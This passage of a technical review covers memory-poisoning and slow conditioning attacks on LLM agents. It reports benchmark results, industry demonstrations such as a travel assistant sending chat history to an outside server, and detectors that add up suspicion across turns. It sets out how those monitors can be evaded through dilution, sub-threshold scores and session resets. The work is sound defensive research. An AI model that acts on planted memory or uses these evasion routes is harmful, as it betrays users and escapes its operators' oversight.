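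| Memory system | Original only | Copies only | Both | Tuned: original only | Tuned: copies only | Tuned: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

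Copies seldom came back alone, but at least one was present in 18–40% of affected sessions, and in 37–63% under the tuned attack. In those sessions, hiding the original from the agent would not have kept the content out of its context. Deleting the original early would work better than these figures imply, because many copies would never have been made.

The tuned attack produced more copies and also made the agent more likely to act on what it retrieved. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but the agent's greater compliance could instead have produced the extra copies, because an agent that obeys more often also writes more records of having obeyed. A more persuasive text would then yield more copies even if the copies had no effect on the agent. Deleting the copies and leaving the original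 in place would help test which explanation is right.

### Retrieval

In MPBench, Hermes acted on 64.7% of the harmful items it had stored, compared with 17.4% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how each agent reads its memory. Hermes copies its memory into its instructions at the start of every session, so any harmful entry is present from the start. OpenClaw reads an entry only if it decides to search its memory and the search returns that entry.

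Roughly 43% of attacks on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw led the agent to store a harmful item and then act on it, an estimate made by multiplying the storage and action rates for each route and averaging the results. Hermes stored about twice as many harmful items and was nearly four times as likely to act on each one, so the difference in how often the agents acted on stored items explains more of the gap.

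Automatic loading probably explains much of this difference, but MPBench cannot show how much, because the two agents also have different instructions and store different notes, and the benchmark's second rate combines retrieval with adoption. Testing one agent with automatic loading and again with on-demand search, with everything else fixed, would isolate the effect. The absolute rates also depend on the second session, which always includes a question related to the harmful entry. An agent that searches on demand would presumably find the entry less often in a randomly chosen week of work.

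MemoryDojo does measure retrieval and adoption separately. These are its results for the ordinary, untuned attack.

| Memory system | Runs in which the item was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Adopted, when retrieved | Later tasks in which it was adopted | Runs with at least one adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
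| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Graphiti and Mem0 have almost the same share of affected tasks, but for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stores the harmful text but often fails to retrieve it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related, and these may omit the text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full text was in memory but in none of the search results. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts before storing anything, and this step lost the harmful content in about four runs in ten. When the content was stored, Mem0 usually retrieved it, but the agent was less likely to follow it.

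Neither Mem0 nor Graphiti was designed as a defence, and the processing that removes harmful content might also remove useful detail. The protection is also fragile, since the tuned attack raised Mem0's storage rate to 77.4% and its share of affected tasks to 21.0%. Graphiti's share of affected tasks was lower, at 9.3%, and it was also the lowest with each of the three other models that Yang and colleagues tried.

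In longer series of up to 60 sessions that mixed tasks from several areas, agents in most systems acted on the tuned content less often as more sessions passed. Letta was the exception. More than 30 sessions after the attack, its rate stayed at around 15%, and it still retrieved the content in over half of the tasks. Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the agent's context, so this result fits the explanation that Dash and colleagues give for Hermes.

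The same system, Letta, did best when its memory was already full. Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed series after loading each memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. Letta's retrieval rate dropped from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on the harmful content, probably because new material had to compete for a place in the core memory and the harmful item seldom got one. Automatic loading is therefore dangerous mainly when a harmful item reaches the part of memory that the agent loads.

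A full memory protected the other systems less. Retrieval in A-MEM and Memora dropped by more than 30 percentage points, and with Memora the agent acted on the content in only 5.3% of later tasks. But a run had about 21 later tasks on average, so 45.2% of Memora's runs still contained at least one where the agent acted on the content.

Harmful content also loses influence within a single long conversation, but more slowly when it is in a skill. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper attacks in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. They planted false information and waited for up to 20 user requests before making the request that would draw on it. As the wait grew longer, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false information was in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. The gap grew from 5.8 to 22.4 points, so a test that stops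 after two requests would miss most of it. The gap probably grew because every new request adds text to the conversation, whereas a skill comes back in the same form whenever the agent uses it.

Operators can limit who is exposed to a harmful item in memory even when they cannot prevent its retrieval. The lowest level of AWS's maturity scale for agent memory is a memory that agents, users and sessions share without partitions. Partitioning memory by user keeps the item out of other users' sessions, though it does not protect the user whose agent saved it.

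### Adoption

In MemoryDojo, agents that retrieved a harmful item under the ordinary attack acted on it about a quarter of the time with four of the memory systems, and 14% of the time with Mem0. The tuned attack raised these rates to between 29% and 64%. Agents were less likely to act when the current task came from a different area than the attack, probably because an instruction about invoices has little bearing on a hotel booking.

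Averaging across runs can hide persistent influence in a few of them, as Letta's results show. Its agent acted on the untuned content in only 16.7% of runs, among the lowest figures, but also in 15.3% of all later tasks. Because these figures are so close, an agent that acted on the content once must generally have kept doing so. With A-MEM, the influence reached far more runs but was intermittent within them. An operator who spot-checks a few sessions would be more likely to notice the problem in an affected Letta agent than in an affected A-MEM agent, although most Letta agents would be unaffected.

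A stored item that fails to cause harm at first can still do so in a later session. Li and colleagues took cases in which two Qwen models had stored the harmful content but not acted on it, and made another triggering request in a fresh session, with no new input from the attacker. For instructions stored in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, cumulative success rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, so about three quarters of the attacks that had failed at first now worked. For false information in memory, the rate rose from 60.7% to 94.3% on Qwen3.5-Plus and from 27.6% to 57.1% on the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash. For instructions in skills, it barely changed, rising from 27.2% to 28.6% on Qwen3.5-Plus.

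These results extend the resampling account to memory. In a conversation, the attacker has to make each attempt. Once an item is in memory, the user's own requests provide the later attempts, so an operator who counts suspicious messages from the attacker would count only one.

Controls outside the model, such as a cap in the purchasing agent's payment software, still work at this stage, but only if someone can state the rule in advance. That is easy for a payment limit but harder for a rule against favouring one supplier among several acceptable ones.

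### How far laboratory success rates carry over

The best-known academic attack on agent memory is MINJA, which Dong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. The attacker sends ordinary queries, as any user would, and has no access to the memory store. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that in tests on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful records entered memory more than 95% of the time and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle electronic health records, these figures come from idealised conditions, and researchers have done little work on how well such attacks work in realistic deployments.

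MemoryDojo gives some independent support to that objection. Its attacks weakened in every system when the memory already held a long harmless history, and in Letta they stopped working. An evaluation that starts with a nearly empty memory will therefore tend to overstate the risk to an agent that has been in use for months. MINJA also depends on how the operator organises memory, because a malicious user can poison only their own agent if each user has a separate store.

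The attack can still do harm, but the 70% figure describes three older or smaller models in one experimental set-up, so it is a poor forecast for any particular product. MPBench and MemoryDojo also have limits. MPBench often gave the agent the harmful text with a label marking it as external data, whereas in real use a tool would have fetched it. MemoryDojo's tasks run in simulated environments.

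### Evidence from real use

The clearest evidence of people trying to alter agents' memories outside the laboratory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. The companies were all real businesses promoting themselves, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. They made the attempts through buttons that offered to summarise a page.

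Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but it counted attempts and gives no figure for how often an assistant's memory changed or how often a changed memory altered a recommendation. It also says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot. The finding shows that ordinary firms have the motive and the tools, including ready-made website plug-ins, but gives little indication of how many users received biased advice.

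In May 2026, a criminal campaign called TrapDoor placed more than 34 malicious packages in the public registries from which programmers download code, in order to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets (The Hacker News, 2026). According to *TrapDoor* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, the malware reportedly also created or changed project files that AI coding tools may read as instructions. Those files are persistent state in the sense used here, so the criminals apparently tried to influence agents through it. SOCRadar does not claim that any agent followed the altered files, and the conventional malware could steal credentials even if none did.

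GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the work. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the law firm Paul, Weiss puts the number of targets at about 30. The people who misled the agent about the purpose of its work were its own users. This is not memory poisoning as Dash and colleagues define it, because the attacker in their definition cannot speak as the user. The case is good evidence that a determined user can mislead an agent into sustained harmful work, but it does not show that an outsider can do so by planting something in the memory of someone else's agent.

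The cases that show influence surviving from one session to the next are demonstrations. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. After each session, the service has a model summarise the conversation and adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. The researchers used a malicious web page to influence that summary. In later conversations, the assistant sent the user's chat history to an outside server without telling the user. Bedrock can keep such summaries for up to 365 days, so a single visit to a malicious page could affect sessions long afterwards.

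Unit 42 ran the assistant with Bedrock's optional guardrails switched off and reported one working example but no success rate. Amazon replied that customers can easily mitigate the problem by turning the guardrails on. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock itself is not at fault and attributes the problem to language models' general inability to tell instructions from data. Both companies sell products meant to block such attacks, and their statements do not establish how well the guardrails would have worked. The results for PromptArmor and the other filters in MPBench suggest that the guardrails would have the most trouble with attacks phrased as ordinary facts.

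Cisco's attack on Claude Code was also a demonstration. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco says that the method, which he calls MemoryTrap, reached the agent's persistent memory and other files it trusts, and that the problem has since been fixed. He warns that one harmful entry could spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proof of concept from another security company, Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page leads a travel assistant to recommend a fake booking service later on. These demonstrations prove that web content can affect an agent's later decisions in realistic software, but they cannot show how often attackers exploit this, because their designers chose the conditions.

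In November 2026, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, believed attackers were not yet using the method broadly. This only partly conflicts with Microsoft's description of the method as "already widespread", because Microsoft was describing its use by marketers. The public cases fit Kasabji's view. TrapDoor is the only one in which criminals seem to have targeted an agent's persistent state, and that was a secondary part of the attack.

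The shortage of known incidents is weaker evidence of low use here than it would be for most kinds of attack. Kasabji explains that the agent may act on a planted item weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. A firm that discovers a fraudulent payment may blame an employee or a faulty model, and the log of the session that caused it may contain no hostile text. Either low use or poor detection could therefore explain the shortage, although low use is the simpler explanation while conventional password theft still works.

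There is even less evidence on slow campaigns. In the advertising attempts, the Bedrock demonstration, the Forcepoint example and the MemoryDojo attacks, the attacker tries to plant a complete item at once. Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning within one series of tasks to future work. By contrast, the purchasing agent's limit rose through ten separate edits, each plausible. A memory system that loses four harmful items in ten, as Mem0 did, would stop a single planted note fairly often, but it would only slow an attacker who can try again in the next session.

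## Why single turns look harmless and how weak signals can be added up

Most security checks on agents examine one message or one action at a time, so a conditioning campaign can pass all of them. With temporal aggregation, the operator scores each turn for suspicion and combines the scores, so ten slightly odd messages can raise an alarm that none would raise alone.

### The case for judging each turn alone

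Many firms send requests to a language model through a proxy, a program that inspects each request and decides whether to pass it on. Corll points out that having a second language model judge every request adds 100–500 milliseconds and a fee, and that attackers can manipulate the second model too. Matching the text against a list of suspicious patterns avoids all three problems.

Methods that look beyond the current turn can take far longer to run. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a defence that simulates an agent's possible next actions. The defence added about 6.7 seconds to each step, which took the agent 3.9 seconds on its own. *DriftGuard* considers measuring the influence of each retrieved memory by leaving that memory out, which means replaying the agent's work once for every memory.

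Judging each turn alone also requires no record of what users said earlier. This is mainly an advantage across sessions, where combining turns would require the operator to keep data about each user. It matters little within a conversation because the proxy usually receives the whole history with every request.

Rules for single actions can work very well on the attacks they fit. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, which compares each tool call with hand-written rules, on attacks that plant one instruction in a simulated office chat system. No attack succeeded on any of the six models, but the rules also blocked 50–90% of harmless runs on two of them. Rules written for one set of tools caught few or no attacks on another set.

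### Where single-turn judgement fails

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark in which a user splits a harmful task across several turns. AgentSpec's rules never triggered because every tool call complied with them, and 80–100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

MT-AgentRisk tests decomposition. The main evidence on slow changes to an agent's memory is a study of 2,614 simulated attack trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina, who describes it in an article that Stuff reprinted. They studied four types of attack, including slow drift and backdoor triggers, which lie dormant until a particular cue appears. Both could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article supports the claim that step-by-step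 checks can miss slow drift, but it gives no detection rates to show how often they do.

The same study found that risk did not always rise steadily. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked less worrying at one stage than at the stage before, and the harm came later. A detector that flags only a run of rising scores would miss these attacks.

Harmful behaviour can also rise over many sessions for an innocent reason, such as a change in the tasks that users set. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests the effect of accumulated memory separately from changes in the tasks. It covers eight memory designs in office-assistant settings and reports that the risk from memory grows over time. This supports looking at an agent's history, although one cannot tell from growing risk alone whether anyone planned it.

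Sometimes two actions that look harmless separately are evidence of an attack when they occur in a particular order. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that successful attacks of one kind required the agent to look up a stored fact before it sent an email. This signal exists only if the agent consults its memory through tool calls that an operator can observe. Hermes loads its memory automatically, so it would not need to make the lookup call.

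### Why adding scores helps

Suppose a detector scores attack turns slightly higher than harmless ones on average, but the scores vary a lot. If the average difference is μ and the standard deviation of each score is σ, then over *n* independent turns the totals differ by *n*μ on average, while the standard deviation of each total is only σ√*n*. Attacks and harmless conversations are therefore √*n* × μ/σ standard deviations apart.

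With μ/σ = 1/3 and normally distributed scores, a random attack turn outscores a random harmless turn 59% of the time. When scores are summed over 36 turns, an attack outscores a harmless conversation 92% of the time. But if only nine of the attack's 36 turns carry any signal, this falls to 64%, because the other 27 add only noise. Much of the design of these detectors is therefore aimed at keeping harmless turns from drowning out the signal.

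### Why an average has a ceiling

An obvious way to score a conversation is to average its turns, perhaps with more weight on recent ones. If turn *i* has score *s*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the result is

average = (Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ) / (Σ *w*ᵢ).

Corll proves that persistence cannot raise the weighted average. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is (0.5 × Σ*w*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ = 0.5, whether the attack lasts four turns or 400. A weighted average can never exceed the highest score in the conversation, so if the alarm threshold is 0.7, an attacker whose messages all score 0.5 can continue indefinitely without triggering it.

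Corll tested the formula on nine handcrafted attacks, with weights rising from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. Five attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and got through, although every user turn matched a suspicious pattern.

Despite the proof, an average can still catch the persistent attacker at some thresholds, such as 0.4. But an alarm set at 0.4 would also go off for a conversation consisting of a single message scoring 0.5. One such message and 20 of them have the same average, so no fixed threshold on the average can separate them.

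### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement keeps the highest score as a starting point and adds to it. Each turn first receives a score from pattern matching. The patterns belong to categories with fixed weights, such as 0.5 for text that tries to change the model's role and 0.3 for claims that someone has authorised an exception. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the conversation is then

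score = peak + 0.45*m* + 0.15(*c* − 1) + *b*,

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. *Peak* is the highest score of any turn, *m* is the share of turns that match at least one pattern, and *c* is the number of different categories matched. If nothing matches, the category term is zero. The bonus *b* includes 0.2 if scores rise over three or more consecutive turns, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request if the score reaches 0.7.

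The first three rows below are Corll's own examples. The last adds 36 harmless turns to the third.

| Conversation | Weighted average | Peak | Share matching | Categories | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four turns: 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 25% | 1 | 0.4125 | Allowed |
| Four turns: 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.875 | Blocked |
| Four turns, all 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.95 | Blocked |
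| Four turns at 0.5 and 36 harmless ones | 0.03–0.07, depending on their position | 0.5 | 10% | 1 | 0.545 | Allowed |

The last two rows contain the same four suspicious messages. The formula removes the ceiling that averaging imposes, but harmless turns can still dilute the score because the persistence term *m* is a ratio. They cannot lower the peak, but they can shrink *m* almost to zero. In this example, six harmless turns are enough, since four matches in ten turns give 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68. An ordinary user who chats for a while before and after an attack could dilute the score that much by accident.

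On a test set of 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Dilution caused at least some of the 54 misses. Fifteen of the missed attacks opened with harmless turns. The other 39 used only categories with a weight of 0.3, and too few of their turns matched a pattern to reach the threshold. According to Corll, most of the 121 false alarms came from role play, creative writing and discussion of what AI systems can do.

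The recall figure is weak evidence about real campaigns. Corll assembled all but nine of the attacks from sentences in an existing collection of adversarial prompts, choosing sentences to fit four of the detector's categories. The test therefore shows mainly that the formula adds up matches as intended. For example, when the multiplier on *m* rose from 0.375 to 0.400 in tuning, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. That change raised the score of a conversation in which every turn scored 0.3 from 0.675 to 0.700, so a whole group of artificial attacks crossed the threshold together.

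Recall was 0% on two other collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. The attackers used innocent language that matched no pattern, so every turn scored zero and so did the total. Corll excludes both collections from the headline results as outside the method's scope, but they are close to the central case for a conditioning campaign. A user can persuade the purchasing agent to raise its spending limit by a fifth without writing anything that resembles an attack.

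The formula also lets through a conversation with one suspicious turn among several harmless ones. Corll counted 60 such conversations as harmless and considered it correct that none set off the alarm. Letting them through reduces false alarms, but one successful write is enough to poison an agent's memory. Corll intends a separate single-turn check to run alongside the formula, and an agent with memory would need it.

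### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an older method for noticing that a series of measurements has shifted. Corll mentions it as an inspiration, though peak plus accumulation works differently. The running total after turn *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is the suspicion score of the turn, *k* is an allowance for the suspicion that harmless turns normally produce, and *S*₀ = 0. If the total reaches a chosen level, the alarm sounds.

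Suppose every turn scores 0.3, the allowance is 0.1 and the alarm is set at 0.7. Each turn adds 0.2, so the total rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8, which triggers the alarm on turn 4. The average would stay at 0.3.

Taking the larger of zero and the new total prevents harmless turns from offsetting later suspicious ones. Without that floor, 36 harmless turns scoring zero would bring the total to −3.6, and an attacker could then send many suspicious messages before the total returned to zero. With the floor, the total is still zero after turn 36. If the next four turns each score 0.5, the second triggers the alarm, whereas peak plus accumulation lets all four through.

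Harmless turns can also dilute the cumulative sum, depending on where they fall. A turn at 0.5 raises the total to 0.4, and four harmless turns bring it back to zero. If at least four harmless turns separate each suspicious turn from the next, the sum never raises an alarm, however many suspicious turns there are.

Because of the allowance, any turn that scores *k* or less adds nothing to the total, so an attacker who keeps every turn at or below 0.1 can continue indefinitely without being detected. Lowering *k* narrows this gap but can let harmless turns add up too. If harmless turns score 0.12 on average and *k* is 0.1, the total rises by about 0.02 per turn and reaches 0.7 after 35 turns of ordinary conversation. The operator therefore has to set *k* between the average score for harmless turns and the average for attacks, and no value works well if the two are nearly equal.

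When the total resets matters just as much. If it returns to zero at the start of each session, the attacker in the first example can start a new session after every third turn, and the total will never exceed 0.6 or trigger the alarm.

The purchasing agent example shows both weaknesses. Suppose a monitor scores each change to the spending limit by its size, so a 20% rise scores 0.2. If the total carries over between sessions, each rise adds 0.1 after the allowance, and the alarm sounds in session 17, when the limit has reached £1,792. That is too late to keep the limit near £500 but in time to stop the £2,900 order. If the total resets after every session, it never passes 0.1. An attacker who settles for 10% rises scores exactly the allowance, *k*, each time, so even a total that carries over stays at zero. The limit would then pass £2,900 after 19 rises, compared with ten at 20%.

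### Learning what a risky session looks like

Both formulas depend on the quality of the scores they combine. A developer can train a detector on examples of attacks and harmless sessions instead of writing patterns by hand. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the approach from payment companies, which judge a transaction partly by the customer's recent behaviour.

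Their detector calculates 42 numbers before each sensitive action. Some describe the current prompt or tool call, and others describe the session so far, such as the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, whether an email recipient is new, and how many turns have passed between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns these numbers into a risk score. Depending on the score, the system allows the action, restricts it (for example, by asking for confirmation) or blocks it.

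Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and held back 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. They tested each detector on partial histories of a session, first after one turn, then after two, and so on. The table compares their detector with three simpler ones.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Recall per partial history | Precision | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
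|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Words in the current turn | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.4 ms |
| Single-step classifier | Text of the current turn | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 43 ms |
| Window classifier | Text of the last three turns | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 43 ms |
| Full detector | 42 features of the session | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.6 ms |

Precision is the share of flagged histories that belonged to attacks. Recall looks low partly because a history counts as an attack from its opening turn, when the user may have done nothing suspicious yet. A detector can miss that turn and still stop the session before harm occurs, which is why the full detector stops 92% of attacks with a recall of 0.66.

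The rise from 0.15 to 0.92 overstates what history contributes, because the single-step classifier and the full detector also differ in their inputs and method. A version of Yu and colleagues' detector that used only the features of the current prompt stopped 62% of attacks, far more than the single-step classifier. Versions with only session features or only cross-turn features stopped 86% and 87%, and all five feature groups together stopped 94% in that experiment. The keyword filter, which looks at one turn at a time, stopped 68% of the attacks. History therefore helped a good deal, but better use of the current turn accounts for much of the gap.

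The attacks also suited the detector. They came in four types, each two to four turns long, and several of the detector's features match a type directly. For instance, one feature tracks bursts of risky tool use, and one type of attack consists of such bursts. Training and test sessions came from the same templates, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a type of attack absent from its training data. For example, they give no evidence that it would flag a campaign that edits a spending limit, which involves no sensitive file or outside email.

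### Adding up changes inside the model

DART, a method from Wang and colleagues, takes its scores from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It does not rely on suspicious wording. DART records the hidden state *h* at the end of each new segment of context, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and measures how far that segment moved *h*.

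To decide which movements matter, Wang and colleagues compared 30 attacks with 30 harmless runs. The difference between the average movement in each group gives a direction *u*. A segment's score *r*ᵢ is its movement along that direction, and the scores add up to

*A*ₜ = Σ *r*ᵢ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*.

The intermediate states cancel, so the total is the distance the model's state has moved along *u* since the point when it had read only its instructions. DART raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold set using harmless runs.

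The first version had the problem of choosing *k*. Harmless segments did not score zero on average, and their scores added up. In one diagnostic test, they averaged −6.0 on the model Qwen3-8B, so the total fell throughout each conversation. In all 40 attacks, it was highest at the opening segment, before the attacker had done anything. Wang and colleagues corrected this by removing from *u* the direction in which harmless segments move on average, and then the main directions in which they vary. These directions of variation mostly reflect ordinary facts about a segment, such as its position in the conversation and whether it came from a tool.

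The correction shows that a detector's results can depend heavily on how it adds up its signals. On the ASEval benchmark, about a quarter of the segments in an attack contain planted instructions. Qwen3-8B scored a segment with planted instructions higher than a clean one in about 69% of pairs, and the correction barely changed that figure. But it raised the share of pairs in which a whole attack outscored a whole harmless run from 71% to 96%.

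Across six models, the corrected method caught 60–85% of the ASEval attacks, up from 7–40%, and raised no false alarms. On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the attack, it caught every attack, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28% and averaged 12%. Each model faced only 40 attacks and 40 harmless runs per benchmark, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

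DART also did well where Corll's patterns failed. Wang and colleagues built another test from a public release of conversations that hide a harmful goal behind innocent questions. The same release contains one of the two collections on which Corll's recall was zero. An uncorrected version of DART caught 92–100% of the successful attacks on five models, with false-positive rates of 7–15%, but only 14% on the sixth. Innocent language can evidently leave a trace inside a model, but an operator would have to check that this happens in their own model.

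Detection did not always prevent harm. When DART detects an attack, it adds a reminder that identifies the segment that contributed most and tells the agent not to follow it. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. DART had detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so the remaining 25% succeeded despite the warning. In tests with a single planted instruction, the reminder sometimes made results worse for the smallest models. Wang and colleagues explain that the reminder quotes the planted instruction, and a weak model may treat the quotation as a new instruction.

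It is less clear that DART would detect conditioning. In a separate test of attacks through planted text, the direction flagged 98% of harmless instructions presented in the same way as malicious ones, but none of the long harmless passages without an instruction, so it was mostly detecting the presence of an outside instruction. It was much weaker when the agent misused a tool without an outside instruction. In that case, attack runs scored higher than harmless ones in 65–71% of pairs on the more capable models. The purchasing agent's final order resembles this second case because the agent is following its own note.

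DART measures movement from *h*₀, the state after the model has read its instructions. In an agent that loads its memory automatically, such as Hermes, those instructions could already contain a harmful note. The note's effect would then be part of *h*₀, and DART's total would leave it out.

DART adds 0.14–0.56 seconds per step, many times more than Yu and colleagues' detector but far less than simulating the agent's future. It also requires access to the model's hidden state, which Wang and colleagues had because they ran all six models on their own hardware. A firm that rents a commercial model over the internet normally receives only the model's replies.

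### Attackers who adapt to the detector

These results all come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Corll assembled conversations from existing prompts and acknowledges that rephrasing can defeat his patterns. Yu and colleagues used fixed templates and leave adaptive attackers to future work. Wang and colleagues used benchmarks that other researchers designed before DART existed.

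Results against a live attacker would probably be worse, because the attacker in Jain and colleagues' contests did far better over repeated attempts than on its first. When a detector blocks or restricts an action, the attacker also learns roughly where the threshold is.

An attacker could adapt to the detector by spacing out suspicious turns, which makes a campaign longer, or by keeping every score below the allowance, which limits how much each turn can achieve. A useful test would therefore report how many more turns an attacker needs once the detector is running, as well as how many attacks it catches. It should also let the attacker open new sessions, because that is the easiest way to reset a running total to zero.

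## Two ways to link evidence across sessions

Attackers can reset a suspicion score by opening a new session unless the operator keeps some evidence after each session ends. Two papers from 2026 differ in what they keep. Azarafrooz keeps the most surprising messages that users send and has a language model judge them together. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman keep a list of the harmful components that an agent has already produced for each user.

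Both papers are mainly about decomposition, and neither tests a conditioning campaign against an agent whose memory changes.

### A buffer of surprising messages

Azarafrooz's monitor starts from a short policy stating what the agent may do and what it must never do. A language model writes example sentences that comply with the policy. An embedding model then turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The compliant examples form a cluster with centre *μ* and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. For a new message with embedding *x*, the monitor calculates a surprise score:

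*s*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

The message's score *s* increases with its distance from the cluster. Its weight is *w* = max(0, *s* − *τ*), with the threshold *τ* set so that about 90% of the compliant examples score below it. The monitor discards messages with zero weight and puts the rest into a buffer with 50 slots.

When the buffer overflows, the monitor merges the two slots *i* and *j* with the lowest value of *d*²/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ), where *d* is the distance between their embeddings and *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are their weights. The merged slot gets their combined weight, but the judging model receives only the text of the heavier message. The judging model reads the slots from heaviest to lightest and decides whether they contain an attack.

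### A list of what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman object that nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking pieces will matter. A copy of a login page becomes incriminating only when the same user obtains an email that links to it. A monitor that scores messages as they arrive may have discarded the evidence of the page by then.

Their detector, Magnet, relies on experts to break each type of attack into the components it needs. After each session, a language model reads the agent's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Session *j* therefore produces a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ. Magnet combines the rows with a bitwise OR:

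*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ.

A component has the value 1 in the user's inventory *V* if it had the value 1 in any session. The alarm sounds when the inventory contains at least a chosen share of any one attack's components.

Suppose someone wants to send false invoices and collects what they need from an office agent in three sessions. The scores below are invented, and the threshold *τ* is 10.

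| Session | What the user obtains | Surprise | Weight in buffer | Magnet's row | Magnet's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names of staff who approve payments | 12 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | An invoice in a supplier's layout | 11 | 1 | 010 | 110 |
| 3 | A letter announcing new bank details | 17 | 7 | 001 | 111 |

After session 3, the buffer holds all three requests, and the judging model has to infer that together they suggest invoice fraud. Magnet instead uses an expert's list of which components belong together. If two of the three components are enough for an alarm, Magnet raises it after session 2. Asking for the same invoice 20 more times would not change the inventory.

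If the buffer had only two slots, the third request would force a merge. Suppose the squared distances are 0.9 between requests 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 1.0 between 2 and 3. Dividing each distance by the pair's combined weight gives 0.30, 0.09 and 0.13. Requests 1 and 3 have the lowest value, so they merge, and the request for names no longer reaches the judging model. When distances are similar, this rule merges the heaviest messages first, which is odd for a monitor because the heaviest messages are the most suspicious.

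### Whether to read requests or results

The two designs also read different text. Azarafrooz's monitor reads what users ask for, while Magnet reads what the agent produces. Azarafrooz defends his choice with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If an attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes what the agent does, and the agent's actions shape the logs, then

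*I*(goal; request) ≥ *I*(goal; actions) ≥ *I*(goal; logs),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. No later stage can reveal more about the goal than the request did.

Isak and Dressman reply that an attacker can reword a request at will, for example by claiming to be a student. The result is harder to disguise, because a false login page has to work as a login page.

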